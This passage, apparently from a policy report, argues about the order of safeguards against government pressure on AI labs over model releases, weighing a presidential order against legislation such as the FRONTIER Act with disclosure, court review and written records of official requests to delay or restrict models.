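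There is a good case for putting the law first, on the grounds that written reasons and contact logs achieve little until a court can enforce them. The top two safeguards could begin with a presidential order, but a president could ignore or revoke it. An administration that has refused to publish its own review framework is unlikely to publish a full list of its calls with companies. The Center for American Progress argues that no president should have sole control over the release of new models, and that any law should provide for disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn a restriction.

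This argument is strong and would justify a different order if Congress were close to passing a law. The law ranks third here because neither bill would stop a president from pressuring the official in charge, or a lab from quietly agreeing to a request. Congress could address both by requiring a written record whenever any official, including White House staff, asks a lab to delay or restrict a model. If Congress added that duty to the FRONTIER Act and let courts enforce it, the law would rank first.
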